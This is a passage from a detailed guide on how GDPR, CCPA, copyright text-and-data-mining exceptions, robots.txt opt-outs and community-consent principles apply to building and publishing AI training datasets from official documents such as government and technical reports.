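| EU: GDPR | Personal data | Personal data |
| California: CCPA | Excluded | Excluded, if the inquiry lawfully published them |
| Canada: PIPEDA | Covered, but probably no consent needed | Covered, and consent probably needed |
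| Singapore: PDPA | Covered, but no consent needed | Covered, but no consent needed |
| India: DPDP Act | Excluded, if the engineer chose to publish it | Excluded only if the patient or a legal duty made them public |

In India, the exclusion is less certain to cover the engineer's name if the employer published the report on its own initiative, because the exclusion depends on whether the engineer "caused" the publication.

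These laws also cover different organisations. California's law applies mainly to for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds, PIPEDA applies mainly to commercial activity, and Singapore's law does not apply to public agencies. A public university in California may therefore be outside the state's privacy law whatever its documents contain, while a university in France has to apply the GDPR to the same files.

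## What the law requires if some personal data remain

Few collections of official documents are free of personal data. Suppose a private team has 5,000 documents from public websites, mostly technical and government reports, and 300 of them name somebody, usually an author or an official. If the team keeps those 300 apart from the rest, the GDPR applies only to those 300. They probably don't require a data-protection impact assessment, but the team's other GDPR duties still apply to them.

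### When a DPIA is compulsory

Article 35 of the GDPR gives three examples of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" and therefore requires a DPIA:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them
- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health or political opinions, or of data on criminal convictions
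- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place that is open to the public

Other processing can also be high-risk. Controllers usually identify it using the nine criteria in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The EDPB, the Working Party's successor, has endorsed these guidelines.

Processing that meets two of the nine criteria usually needs a DPIA, and sometimes one criterion is enough. But the Working Party thinks a DPIA is unlikely to be necessary for a single doctor's patient files, even though they meet two criteria by containing sensitive data about vulnerable people. If processing meets the criteria but the controller considers the risk low, the controller must record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer. When it is unclear whether a DPIA is needed, the Working Party recommends doing one.

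Each national data protection authority must also publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish a list of processing that does not. A team should check its country's lists before it counts criteria. In their February 2026 opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS supported replacing the national lists with common ones, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides.

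Failing to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A web crawl and a small collection compared

The table applies the nine criteria to a general web crawl and to the 5,000 official documents. It assumes that both teams are training a language model and that the official documents name people only in their professional roles.

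| Criterion | Web crawl | Official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | No, unless the team builds profiles | No |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | No | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguable, if the team keeps returning to the same pages | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | No |
| Large scale | Yes | No |
| Combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Probably | Unlikely |
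| Vulnerable people | Yes | No |
| Innovative technology | Probably | Arguable |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | Arguable, because deleting data from a trained model is hard | No |

The crawl clearly meets three criteria and probably meets two more, so it needs a DPIA. The official documents clearly meet none.

Some of these answers depend on how one reads the criteria. To judge scale, the Working Party considers the number of people, the volume of data, and the duration and geographical extent of the processing. *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies this to AI. It advises developers to ask whether a very large number of people are involved, because a large amount of training data does not by itself make the processing large-scale. Processing a billion words of statutes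 that contain 300 names is therefore not large-scale processing of personal data.

The Working Party's criterion on vulnerable people concerns an imbalance of power between the person and the controller, and it counts employees as vulnerable. Most people who wrote technical reports were employees at the time, but the team does not employ them, so they are not vulnerable in relation to it. A ministry that built a dataset from its own staff's reports would have more reason to treat the criterion as met.

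Innovation is the hardest criterion to score. The CNIL counts new AI techniques whose risks are still poorly understood, and in 2024 it gave deep learning as an example. It excludes techniques that developers have tested in real conditions for several years. Deep learning is no longer new, but most language models depend on it, so a cautious team would treat this criterion as met.

In that case, one unexpected document can change the result. A report that names a patient and describes an illness adds both sensitive data and data about a vulnerable person, which raises the score from one to three. The CNIL would still let the team skip a DPIA if the team could establish with sufficient certainty that nobody faces a high risk, but removing the patient's details would be much quicker.

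The CNIL is stricter about general-purpose models. It considers a DPIA necessary in most cases if developing such a model involves personal data, because nobody can list all the model's future uses. It sets no minimum number of people. A team that compiles the 300 documents may therefore need no DPIA, while a French company that trains a general-purpose model on them would usually need one. The CNIL's view does not bind other countries' authorities.

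A DPIA for a small collection can be short. It has to describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks. One DPIA can cover several similar datasets. The team has to complete it before collection starts and review it if the risks change, for example after adding a new type of document.

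### A legal basis for keeping names

The Article 29 Working Party stressed that controllers who need no DPIA must still manage the risks to people. Controllers also need one of the GDPR's six legal bases to process any personal data.

The legal basis for private teams is usually legitimate interest. Public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks, so a public university will often need to rely on a task in the public interest, which EU or national law must provide for. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), an April draft, mention a Finnish data protection act and a Swedish law on higher education as examples of such laws. A private body can also use the public-interest basis if the law covers its work.

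Legitimate interest has three conditions, and the team must meet all of them.

**The interest must be legitimate**, meaning lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. "Training a model to summarise engineering reports" would probably qualify, but "possible future uses in AI" would not. Developers of general-purpose models may not yet know exactly how their models will be used. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB recommends that they at least say whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

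**The processing must be necessary.** The personal data must help achieve the purpose, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less on people. This is the hardest condition for the bridge report to meet. A model can learn to summarise the report without knowing who wrote it, so the team could replace the engineer's name with a placeholder and lose very little.

A team may have good reasons to keep names. Removing them can damage texts such as court decisions, and a licence may require credit to the author. The team should record its reason for keeping each kind of personal detail, because a reason for keeping authors' names does not justify keeping their phone numbers.

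**People's interests must not override the team's.** The team weighs its interest against the effect on the people concerned, considering how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences, and what those people could reasonably expect. The engineer's details are professional, and someone who signs a published report expects strangers to read it. According to the EDPB, people are generally more likely to expect others to process data that they themselves have made visible to everyone, but they don't expect this for every purpose, and a privacy notice alone doesn't create the expectation.

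If people's interests weigh more, the team can add safeguards and repeat the test. Only safeguards that go beyond the team's existing legal duties count, so completing a compulsory DPIA would not help. The team could instead let people opt out before collection or remove duplicate documents, which makes a model less likely to memorise and repeat their contents.

The EDPB describes one text model that would generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible sources in which people have clearly made the content public themselves, and respects copyright holders' objections. The developer also limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights, and names its sources in a public privacy policy.

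Official reports differ somewhat from this example, because the institution usually publishes them and the people named may have had no say in publication. The team can probably still rely on legitimate interest for the bridge engineer's name, but it has to justify this itself. In another of the EDPB's examples, an organisation that collects public voice recordings for a commercial voice generator without additional safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interest.

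A team that reuses somebody else's public dataset also needs its own legal basis, but it does not have to investigate the first team's compliance in depth. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) recommends checking that the description names the source, that nothing suggests a crime such as a data leak, that the dataset's lawfulness is not in obvious doubt, and that it contains no sensitive data. If it does contain sensitive data, the team should make further checks.

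### Collecting less

The principle of data minimisation allows large training sets, but not personal data that the purpose does not require. The EDPB expects developers, before collection, to consider using synthetic data, define precise criteria for what to collect, and exclude websites likely to contain unnecessary or sensitive details. For official documents, this could mean skipping staff directories and annexes that only list contacts.

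Personal data must also be accurate. The EDPB recommends official, well-maintained sources, which favours a collection of government reports over a general crawl. It also recommends recording when the team collected each item. A 2015 report may name a head of bridge safety who has since left the job, and a date keeps readers from assuming that the information is current.

### Telling the people concerned

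Article 14 of the GDPR requires controllers to inform people when they obtain their personal data from another source. Under Article 14(5)(b), a controller need not contact people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To decide whether the effort is disproportionate, the controller weighs it against how not being told would affect people, considering the dataset as a whole. The number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards all matter.

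The EDPB's draft on scraping gives two examples of how developers must inform people whose data they collect. If a developer collects social media and forum posts going back 20 years, which contain no direct identifiers and may concern millions of people, a public notice is enough, along with other safeguards. A developer that collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, has to inform them individually.

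This is awkward for small collections. If the 300 reports are recent and print their authors' email addresses on the cover, the team could write to all the authors in an afternoon, whereas a company that has crawled much of the web could not contact everyone in its data. The team can argue that even this effort is disproportionate because an author loses so little by not being told. That argument is reasonable for a name on a cover, but the EDPB's second example suggests that a regulator might not accept it. Removing the names and addresses during collection would avoid most of the problem.

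The argument against individual notice is stronger for old reports. In its draft on research, the EDPB says such notice may be disproportionate when a dataset is more than ten years old or when contact details are probably out of date. Notice may also be disproportionate when many people are involved, but not if the controller can easily and lawfully get most of their contact details, for example from a public register. The EDPB does not want private developers outside research, archiving and statistics to rely on this exception routinely.

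A controller that uses the exception must publish the information instead, usually on its website. The notice must cover the kinds of personal data, the purpose, the legal basis, the sources, and people's rights and how to exercise them. For scraped data, it should also describe the crawler. If the controller cannot list every source, it should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why. The EDPB considers it good practice to provide a searchable list of web addresses with collection dates. A team that has made an inventory of its documents already has most of this information.

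### Sensitive details found by accident

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as a named patient's illness in an inquiry report, unless a specific exception applies. The processing also needs an ordinary legal basis.

Large crawls will almost inevitably collect some data like this. The EDPB thinks developers may be able to rely on GC and Others (2019), a case about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, and after a request from the person concerned. To use this reasoning, a developer must show that:

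- its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this
- it is difficult or impossible to know whether the material contains such data, and so to exclude them
- it takes effective measures to stop the data from spreading

The measures range from filtering data before collection to monitoring the finished model's output. The developer must also delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them.

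This reasoning is much less useful for a small collection. A team with 5,000 documents can search them and read the doubtful ones, so it would struggle to show that it could not have known about the personal data in them. Once the team has recorded the patient in its inventory, it is deliberately keeping personal data if it leaves the report unchanged.

Another exception covers sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Under the EDPB's draft on research, the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to the general public. The woman who described her illness in a signed consultation response, knowing that the ministry would publish it, probably meets this test. Her son does not, because she was the one who disclosed his illness.

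### What the draft on scraping leaves out

Besides public bodies, the draft excludes non-generative AI, such as a model that sorts contracts into categories, and data brokers that hold scraped datasets for others and do not intend to train models themselves. The broker exclusion may cover a charity that collects government reports solely so that others can train on them.

The GDPR still applies to all these teams, and much of the draft's reasoning on legitimate interest and notice comes from general guidance. They should be more careful about relying on the EDPB's examples, in which the scraper or its client is developing a model.

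The draft may also change. In mid-November 2026, after the consultation had closed, the EDPB's page still listed only the first version.

### Research and the value of an ethics review

The GDPR has more flexible rules for scientific research, including privately funded research. The EDPB's draft on research proposes six factors for deciding what qualifies. The table pairs each factor with evidence that a dataset team might offer.

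| Factor | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | A research plan with a hypothesis or stated objective |
| Adherence to ethical standards | An ethics board's approval or written determination |
| Verifiability and transparency | A published paper that documents the methods |
| Autonomy and independence | Qualified researchers who choose their own questions and methods |
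| Aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Results that are useful to others, even if the team also profits |
| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | A research grant or a favourable expert review |

A controller can presume that a project is scientific research if it meets all six factors. A project that misses a factor can still qualify, but the controller has to justify treating it as research. Selecting, extracting and filtering data for a research project, before any experiments, can also count as part of the research.

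In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up and a university faculty study bias in generative models, submit the project to the university's independent ethics board, and publish a peer-reviewed paper. Their work qualifies even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases for its own marketing does not qualify.

Skipping ethics review can therefore put a team at a disadvantage under data-protection law. The factor is adherence to ethical standards, which does not strictly require board approval, and a team whose field does not require review of public documents has probably followed those standards. But the controller has to demonstrate this, and a letter from a board is convenient proof. The EDPB also lists ethical approval and oversight among the safeguards that research may need. A short written determination that no review is necessary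 could help a European team even if no ethics rule required it.

Research status makes it easier to justify public notice instead of individual notice, and permits longer storage. It also adds significant weight to the controller's side of the balancing test. A controller reusing personal data for a new purpose must normally check that it is compatible with the original purpose, but the GDPR presumes that research is compatible.

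That presumption helps a ministry that wants to turn its own consultation responses into a research dataset. It matters less to an outside team that collects documents for research from the start. If that team later uses its dataset for an ordinary commercial product, it has to carry out the compatibility test. The CNIL says reuse always requires a legal basis and notice, even for a compatible purpose. A similar presumption covers processing for statistical purposes, but the CNIL does not count training a model with statistical methods as such processing.

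In return for this flexibility, researchers must use anonymous data if that serves the purpose, and otherwise replace identifiers with codes. They may process directly identifying data only if this is strictly necessary, so a research team must still ask why it needs the engineer's name. Publishing such data is normally appropriate only with consent or in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians.

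### Possible changes to the law

The Digital Omnibus could change some of these rules. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's negotiating position would add an article stating that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI. Many developers already rely on it, but the legality of doing so has been disputed. The proposed article refers to the existing legal basis, so a team would probably still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test. White reported that the Council also wants new safeguards that would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training.

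The EDPB and the EDPS saw no need for these plans to include a separate rule on AI, but asked for a clear right to object and more transparency if legislators keep it. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

The Omnibus would also define scientific research. EDRi's *analysis GDPR article by article* (2026) opposed any expansion of the current concept because it could blur the line between research in the public interest and commercial product development. The EDPB and the EDPS supported a harmonised definition. The wording may determine whether companies that build datasets can use the research rules.

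## Whose consent is needed, and when none is

A team that says it needed no consent may be thinking of only one of four permissions. A research participant agrees to take part in a study, a data subject consents to the processing of their personal data, a copyright holder grants a licence, and a website operator lets a crawler copy pages. Different people give these permissions, and one permission does not replace another.

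If a woman describes her illness in a signed consultation response and agrees that the ministry can publish it, she has not also agreed to take part in a study or consented to model training under the GDPR. She probably still owns the copyright in what she wrote. As the website's operator, the ministry can let a crawler in, but it can license her text only if the terms of the consultation gave it that right.

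| Permission | Who gives it | When a team needs it | Why published, non-personal text may not need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to take part in research | The participant | The research has human subjects, and no exemption or waiver applies | It involves no human subject |
| Consent under the GDPR | The data subject | The controller chooses consent as its legal basis | It contains no personal data |
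| Copyright licence | The rights holder, often a publisher or employer | The team copies or publishes protected text, and no exception applies | It is in the public domain or already has an open licence |
| Permission to crawl | The website operator | The team collects pages automatically, though the legal force of a refusal varies | The operator has not refused |

If the text is public and contains nothing about people, the team can usually ignore the first two permissions but still has to consider the other two. For example, a technical standard for steel bolts may name nobody, but the organisation that sells it can still object to its inclusion in a free dataset.

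### Participants and data subjects

Research under exemption 4 needs neither participant consent nor full board review. SACHRP described exemptions as an attempt to balance the common good of new knowledge against limits on people's autonomy. It expected boards to waive consent for most other AI research because researchers could not practicably do the work if they had to ask everyone.

Under the GDPR, consent must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what the person wants. The EDPB has doubts about consent for scraping, partly because it is difficult to reach everyone. It also points out that some people do not know their data are online, and that posting on an open page does not amount to consent to scraping for a specific purpose.

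A missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent either. Website operators use this file to list the pages that crawlers should not fetch. Failing to write one is not an unambiguous indication of anything, and the operator is usually not the data subject. The engineer who wrote the bridge report has no control over the robots.txt file on their employer's website.

A refusal in robots.txt still matters, however. The EDPB advises developers to leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA. Refusals also affect the balancing test for legitimate interest. Users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their posts if the platform has no ban on scraping and tells them that others may do it, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training on their data. Most official websites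 probably fall between these examples, because they neither block crawlers nor warn the people named in their documents.

### How websites refuse crawlers

A robots.txt file is a text file at a website's root address. Each group of rules names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all crawlers, and then lists the parts of the site that it should not fetch. An operator can therefore disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still allow Google's search crawler.

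Compliance with these files is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl (a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text in AI training sets) obeyed them. But according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement system, the internet company Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

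The proposal also argues that robots.txt only signals a preference, and that websites are now using it as a licensing system. It works poorly as one because its rules name crawlers rather than uses. An operator who wants to opt out of AI training has to know the name of every training crawler. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, also keeps the pages from researchers who use the archive for other purposes.

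Newer signals instead describe how content may be used. Cloudflare's Content Signals add a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt, and the TDM Reservation Protocol lets a site declare that it reserves its rights over text and data mining.

Some websites block crawlers without stating the refusal in any file. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of popular websites, found that 25% of those behind Cloudflare's network blocked GPTBot. Only 9% blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, so the cause is probably a default rule against training crawlers such as GPTBot. A team that takes its documents from an existing archive would not notice these blocks.

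### Licences and text and data mining

Copyright protects a document's wording whether or not the document mentions a person. Some official texts are exempt. US federal government works, for example, have no copyright in the United States, and German law excludes statutes and court decisions. Many governments publish their other documents under open licences, which give permission in advance on conditions such as crediting the source. Company policies and technical standards are usually protected.

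The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data. Under Article 3, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders cannot opt out. Under Article 4, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, points out that the directive prevents contracts from overriding Article 3, but not Article 4. A website's terms may therefore also exclude mining under Article 4. As of October 2026, the Court of Justice had not decided whether Article 4 applies to training a language model.

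Both exceptions allow copying but not publication. A university could download 5,000 company policies and analyse them under Article 3, but it would need a licence or some other ground to offer the full texts for download.

It is also unclear what counts as a reservation. The directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example for online content, but national rules differ. Germany accepts only a machine-readable reservation, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia does not require any particular form.

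Courts have not settled what counts as a valid machine-readable refusal. In Kneschke v LAION, a dispute over a dataset for AI training, the Regional Court of Hamburg remarked that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable. In December 2025, the appeal court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient as a refusal because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

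A team that relies on Article 4 should therefore read the website's terms as well as its robots.txt file, and treat a clear refusal in either as a reservation. This may exclude a few documents the team could lawfully have used, but it is much cheaper than litigating the point.

### How common refusals are

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced how refusals spread after AI companies announced their crawlers. They studied about 14,000 web domains behind three training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, combining the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each corpus with 10,000 random domains that appear in all three. For each domain, they checked monthly archived copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

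Language models process text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. In mid-2023, about 1% of tokens came from domains whose robots.txt files completely barred at least one of a group of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest domains, the share rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of the C4 dataset, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

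Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted if it barred even one crawler, so their totals overstate what any single developer would lose. The largest domains in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens but Meta's from only 4.1%. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase in restrictions. Government sites supplied only about 1% of the text, so the study is weak evidence about ministries' reports. Longpre and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming that a site without restrictions had consented.

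Later studies counted websites instead of tokens. In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. News outlets blocked it more often (34.2%) than education sites (9%) or shopping sites (4%).

Refusals are rarer on ordinary websites. In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five countries and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the site lists came from Common Crawl, which seldom includes sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

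Lawenda also examined who had set the signals. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from a single template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Shoptet's default setting allows search engines and refuses AI training. Without those shops, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84%. Settings that are on by default were active on 60–95% of a provider's sites, but at most 2.1% of owners switched on an optional one.

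Many opt-outs are a hosting company's default setting, which the website's owner may never have considered. The owner also may not hold the copyright in the documents. Whether a default counts as the rights holder's decision is legally unsettled. A dataset team usually can't tell who chose the setting, so it should respect the opt-out.

If so few owners change a setting, the absence of a refusal is poor evidence that an owner approves of AI training.

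### Applying refusals to text already collected

Many training sets draw on crawls that are years old, so a website may have refused AI crawlers only after its pages were copied. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities, decided to respect these later refusals (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They ranked domains by how much text each contributed to two large web corpora, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They then downloaded the robots.txt files still available in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers from certain content, the team removed that content from every crawl back to 2013.

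This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical* (2025) found that developers can train capable models on data that comply with such restrictions, although its experiments used only models that a university could afford to train.

The Apertus team treated text as usable when a robots.txt file was unavailable. This is compatible with the EDPB's position because the two concern different permissions. Article 4 of the copyright directive allows mining unless the rights holder objects, so silence can be enough. Silence is never consent under the GDPR, so a team that keeps personal data needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interest.

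The newer version, which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5*, also uses images, and its developers had to decide what to do about websites with no robots.txt file on record. In one large collection of web pages with images, excluding the domains that had refused removed about 2% of the data. Treating missing information as a refusal, by keeping only the domains in the team's robots.txt database, would have removed about 96% and made the collection almost useless.

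Some of the image datasets recorded only the address of the server hosting each image, not the page where it appeared, so the team could not apply the opt-outs to them and noted this in its records. Xu and colleagues also excluded material under non-commercial, research-only and share-alike licences. For some collections assembled from several sources, they approved individual sources or records instead of relying on the licence of the whole collection.

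All this is much easier with a few thousand official documents, which may come from only fifty or sixty websites. Someone can read each site's robots.txt file and terms, save dated copies, and check them again just before release. The team should also keep each document's original web address, which it will need to apply later refusals and answer removal requests.

### What people expect of researchers

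The best-known evidence on what people expect from researchers is a survey of 268 Twitter users by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes. According to CU Boulder (2018), Fiesler's university, she said that most users may not know that researchers study their tweets. The University of Kentucky, where Proferes worked, reported that most respondents thought researchers should ask for permission and wrongly believed that failing to ask would break Twitter's terms of service.

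The survey's findings are a serious problem for the argument that people who post in public have accepted any later use of their posts. Many of them did not know how their posts could be used and were relying on a protection that did not exist. The survey is small and old, though, and covers only one platform. After several years of publicity about AI training, more people probably know that others may reuse what they post, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more willing to allow it.

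The findings only partly apply to institutional documents. A ministry that publishes a white paper knows that strangers will quote and analyse it, and it can state its conditions in a licence. The survey therefore gives no reason to ask the ministry's permission for research. The findings are more relevant to individuals whose words appear in official documents, such as members of the public who respond to a consultation or patients whom an inquiry quotes. They may understand that the government will publish their words but not imagine that those words will end up in a training set.

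### Texts about an Indigenous people

All four permissions come from an individual or an organisation, but some people argue that a community should also have a say over texts about it. The best-known statement of this view is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles apply to information about a people's lands, resources and culture as well as to data about its members. They are non-binding guidance, but they draw on the 2007 UN declaration that recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.

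Suppose a government report on a land claim describes where a community buries its dead and how it uses medicinal plants. The report names nobody, the government has released it under an open licence, and the website allows crawlers. A dataset team needs no further permission under the rules above. But the elders who gave officials this information may have done so only to establish the claim, and publishing it in a training set could help strangers find the graves or profit from the plants.

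Ethics boards are poorly placed to prevent harm to groups, even when they review a project. SACHRP noted that US boards may count benefits to society in a project's favour, but that most would interpret the rules as preventing them from considering harm to groups. It thought the most important harms from AI research affect groups rather than individuals.

Requiring community consent is open to several objections. It is often unclear who can give it, since a people may have several representative bodies that disagree, and many members may live elsewhere. A veto could also obstruct the study of public records, including records of how a government treated the community. Leaving texts out may make language models worse in Indigenous languages, which some speakers would regret. Almost any national law on land, fishing or schools affects Indigenous peoples, so a rule that covered every text about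 them would have no obvious limit.

These objections are persuasive for statutes and general policy documents, but much less so for the land-claim report, where the information came from the community and the possible harm is specific. Canada's TCPS 2 does not require researchers to engage with a community if they use only publicly available information, but it suggests seeking culturally informed advice if the information comes from an identifiable community. A dataset team could do the same by setting such reports aside and asking the community's representative body about them before release. If the team gets no answer, it can leave out the passages on graves and plants and keep the rest.

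## What changes when the dataset is published

Permission to collect and analyse documents does not include permission to pass them on. British copyright law and the EU's text and data mining exceptions both make this distinction. Under section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable. But a researcher who transfers the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission, even by emailing it to a colleague, infringes copyright.

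Privacy law can also treat publishing public records differently from collecting them. In Finland, people can consult each other's taxable income at local tax offices. Two companies hired people to collect these records by hand, printed the names and incomes of 1.2 million people in a newspaper, and offered the data through a text-message service. The Finnish authorities accepted the collection but prohibited publication in that form and on that scale. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held, by fifteen votes to two (Voorhoof, 2017), that the ban did not violate the companies' freedom of expression.

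The Court reasoned that a public interest in access to records does not automatically create a public interest in releasing them in bulk, unaltered and without analysis. The tax offices had prohibited copying records to memory sticks, and journalists who wanted digital records had to state that they would not publish them as a list. The companies argued that each person blended in among so many others. A dataset team might make the same argument about a few names in a million documents. The Court rejected it because data-protection law is meant to address mass collection and dissemination.

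The judgment does not make every republication of public records unlawful. The Court was reviewing one country's decision and gave that country wide discretion, partly because few European countries open tax records to this extent. A ministry that puts a report online for anyone to download has set no comparable conditions, and a byline reveals much less about a person than their income does. The case matters more for registers and court files that people can normally consult only one at a time.

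### What other people can do with the files

While a dataset stays on a team's own server, the team knows who can read it and roughly what other data those people have. After publication, anyone can combine it with whatever other data they have. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB recommends a safety margin when an assessment of anonymity depends on what particular people can do, because a later data leak may supply the information they need to identify someone. A publisher needs a generous margin because it can't recall the files.

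Appearing in a collection can itself reveal something about a person. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a person called Alex belongs to a rowing club. That is fairly harmless, but inferring from a collection of patients' letters that someone was treated at an addiction clinic would not be.

Bringing documents together also makes them easier to search. Suppose a builder's name appears in the planning minutes of twelve councils, on twelve websites with poor search functions. In a single dataset, one query finds every recorded dispute between the builder and a neighbour. Combining documents can also create risks when they contain no personal data. Inspection reports on fifty bridges may each be harmless, but together they could show which crossings in a region are weakest. Neither the Common Rule nor the GDPR covers that risk, so the team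 has to consider it separately.

Downloaded copies of the dataset also stay the same when the source changes. If a ministry corrects a load table in a published report, existing copies still contain the error. They also still contain a statute that a parliament has since repealed, or a letter that an agency posted by mistake and took down.

### Who is responsible after release

If personal data remain in the dataset, the team that decides to publish it is a controller for the publication, even though the documents were already online. The team needs a legal basis for publishing the data as well as for its own research. The basis for publishing can be harder to establish, because the team has to justify giving them to people whose purposes it doesn't know.

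Later users are responsible for their own processing. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB adds that the organisation that scraped the data is not, in principle, responsible for that reuse. The publisher still has duties, however. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a controller that has to erase personal data it has made public must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers processing the data that the person has asked for erasure.

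Publishers of corpora have little direct guidance on this. The scraping draft excludes public bodies and data brokers that don't train models, so it does not directly address many of the libraries and charities that publish text collections. A public university that publishes a corpus may be excluded on both grounds. If the corpus is for research, the EDPB's separate draft on scientific research is the better source.

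The scraping draft recommends that developers who use an existing dataset tell people how to contact the controller it came from, link to that controller's website, and explain the conditions under which the data were collected. A publisher can make this possible by keeping a permanent page with that information. The anonymisation draft warns controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone can still identify the people in them, which is relevant to the wording of that page.

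### Forms of release

A team that has finished its analysis does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Form of release | What it protects | What it costs in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Nothing beyond what the team removed beforehand | Nothing, as long as the same version stays available |
| Addresses only | The source's control over later corrections and deletions | Files move, change and disappear |
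| Extracted features, such as word counts | Most of the original wording | Others can repeat only the analyses that use those features |
| Gated access | The text, from people the team has not approved | Others depend on the team to keep approving requests |

Full text is the best choice for statutes and openly licensed reports. Anyone can check the results, and there is little to protect.

A team that publishes only a list of web addresses avoids distributing copies, but it may still have to make copies to compile the list. The dataset in Kneschke v LAION provides links to images paired with text, but LAION downloaded the photographer's picture to build it, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the Hamburg appeal court held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research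 because it is a non-commercial association that does research on AI. A further appeal is pending.

Lists of web addresses go out of date. If 5% of the links stopped working each year, about 77% would still work after five years. The team can publish each address with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that later users can tell whether they have the same version. Addresses are a poor choice if the team has removed names from the documents, because the links lead to the signed originals.

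Extracted features are more useful for research on language than for training models. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* tells researchers never to share the copies they made under the British exception, but says they can normally publish their code and findings, such as frequency data. A table of word counts is enough to check a claim that privacy policies have become longer, but not to train a model that summarises them. Features can also reveal more than the team intended. A rare surname remains visible in a word count, and long overlapping phrases may let someone reassemble whole passages.

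Gated access can range from a short form to review by a committee. The account usermodsky publishes a collection of Bluesky posts labelled as graphic or intolerant, and users must agree to share their contact information before they can download it. This excludes hardly anyone, but it gives the publisher a list of people to notify if something goes wrong. That list is also personal data, which the publisher has to protect.

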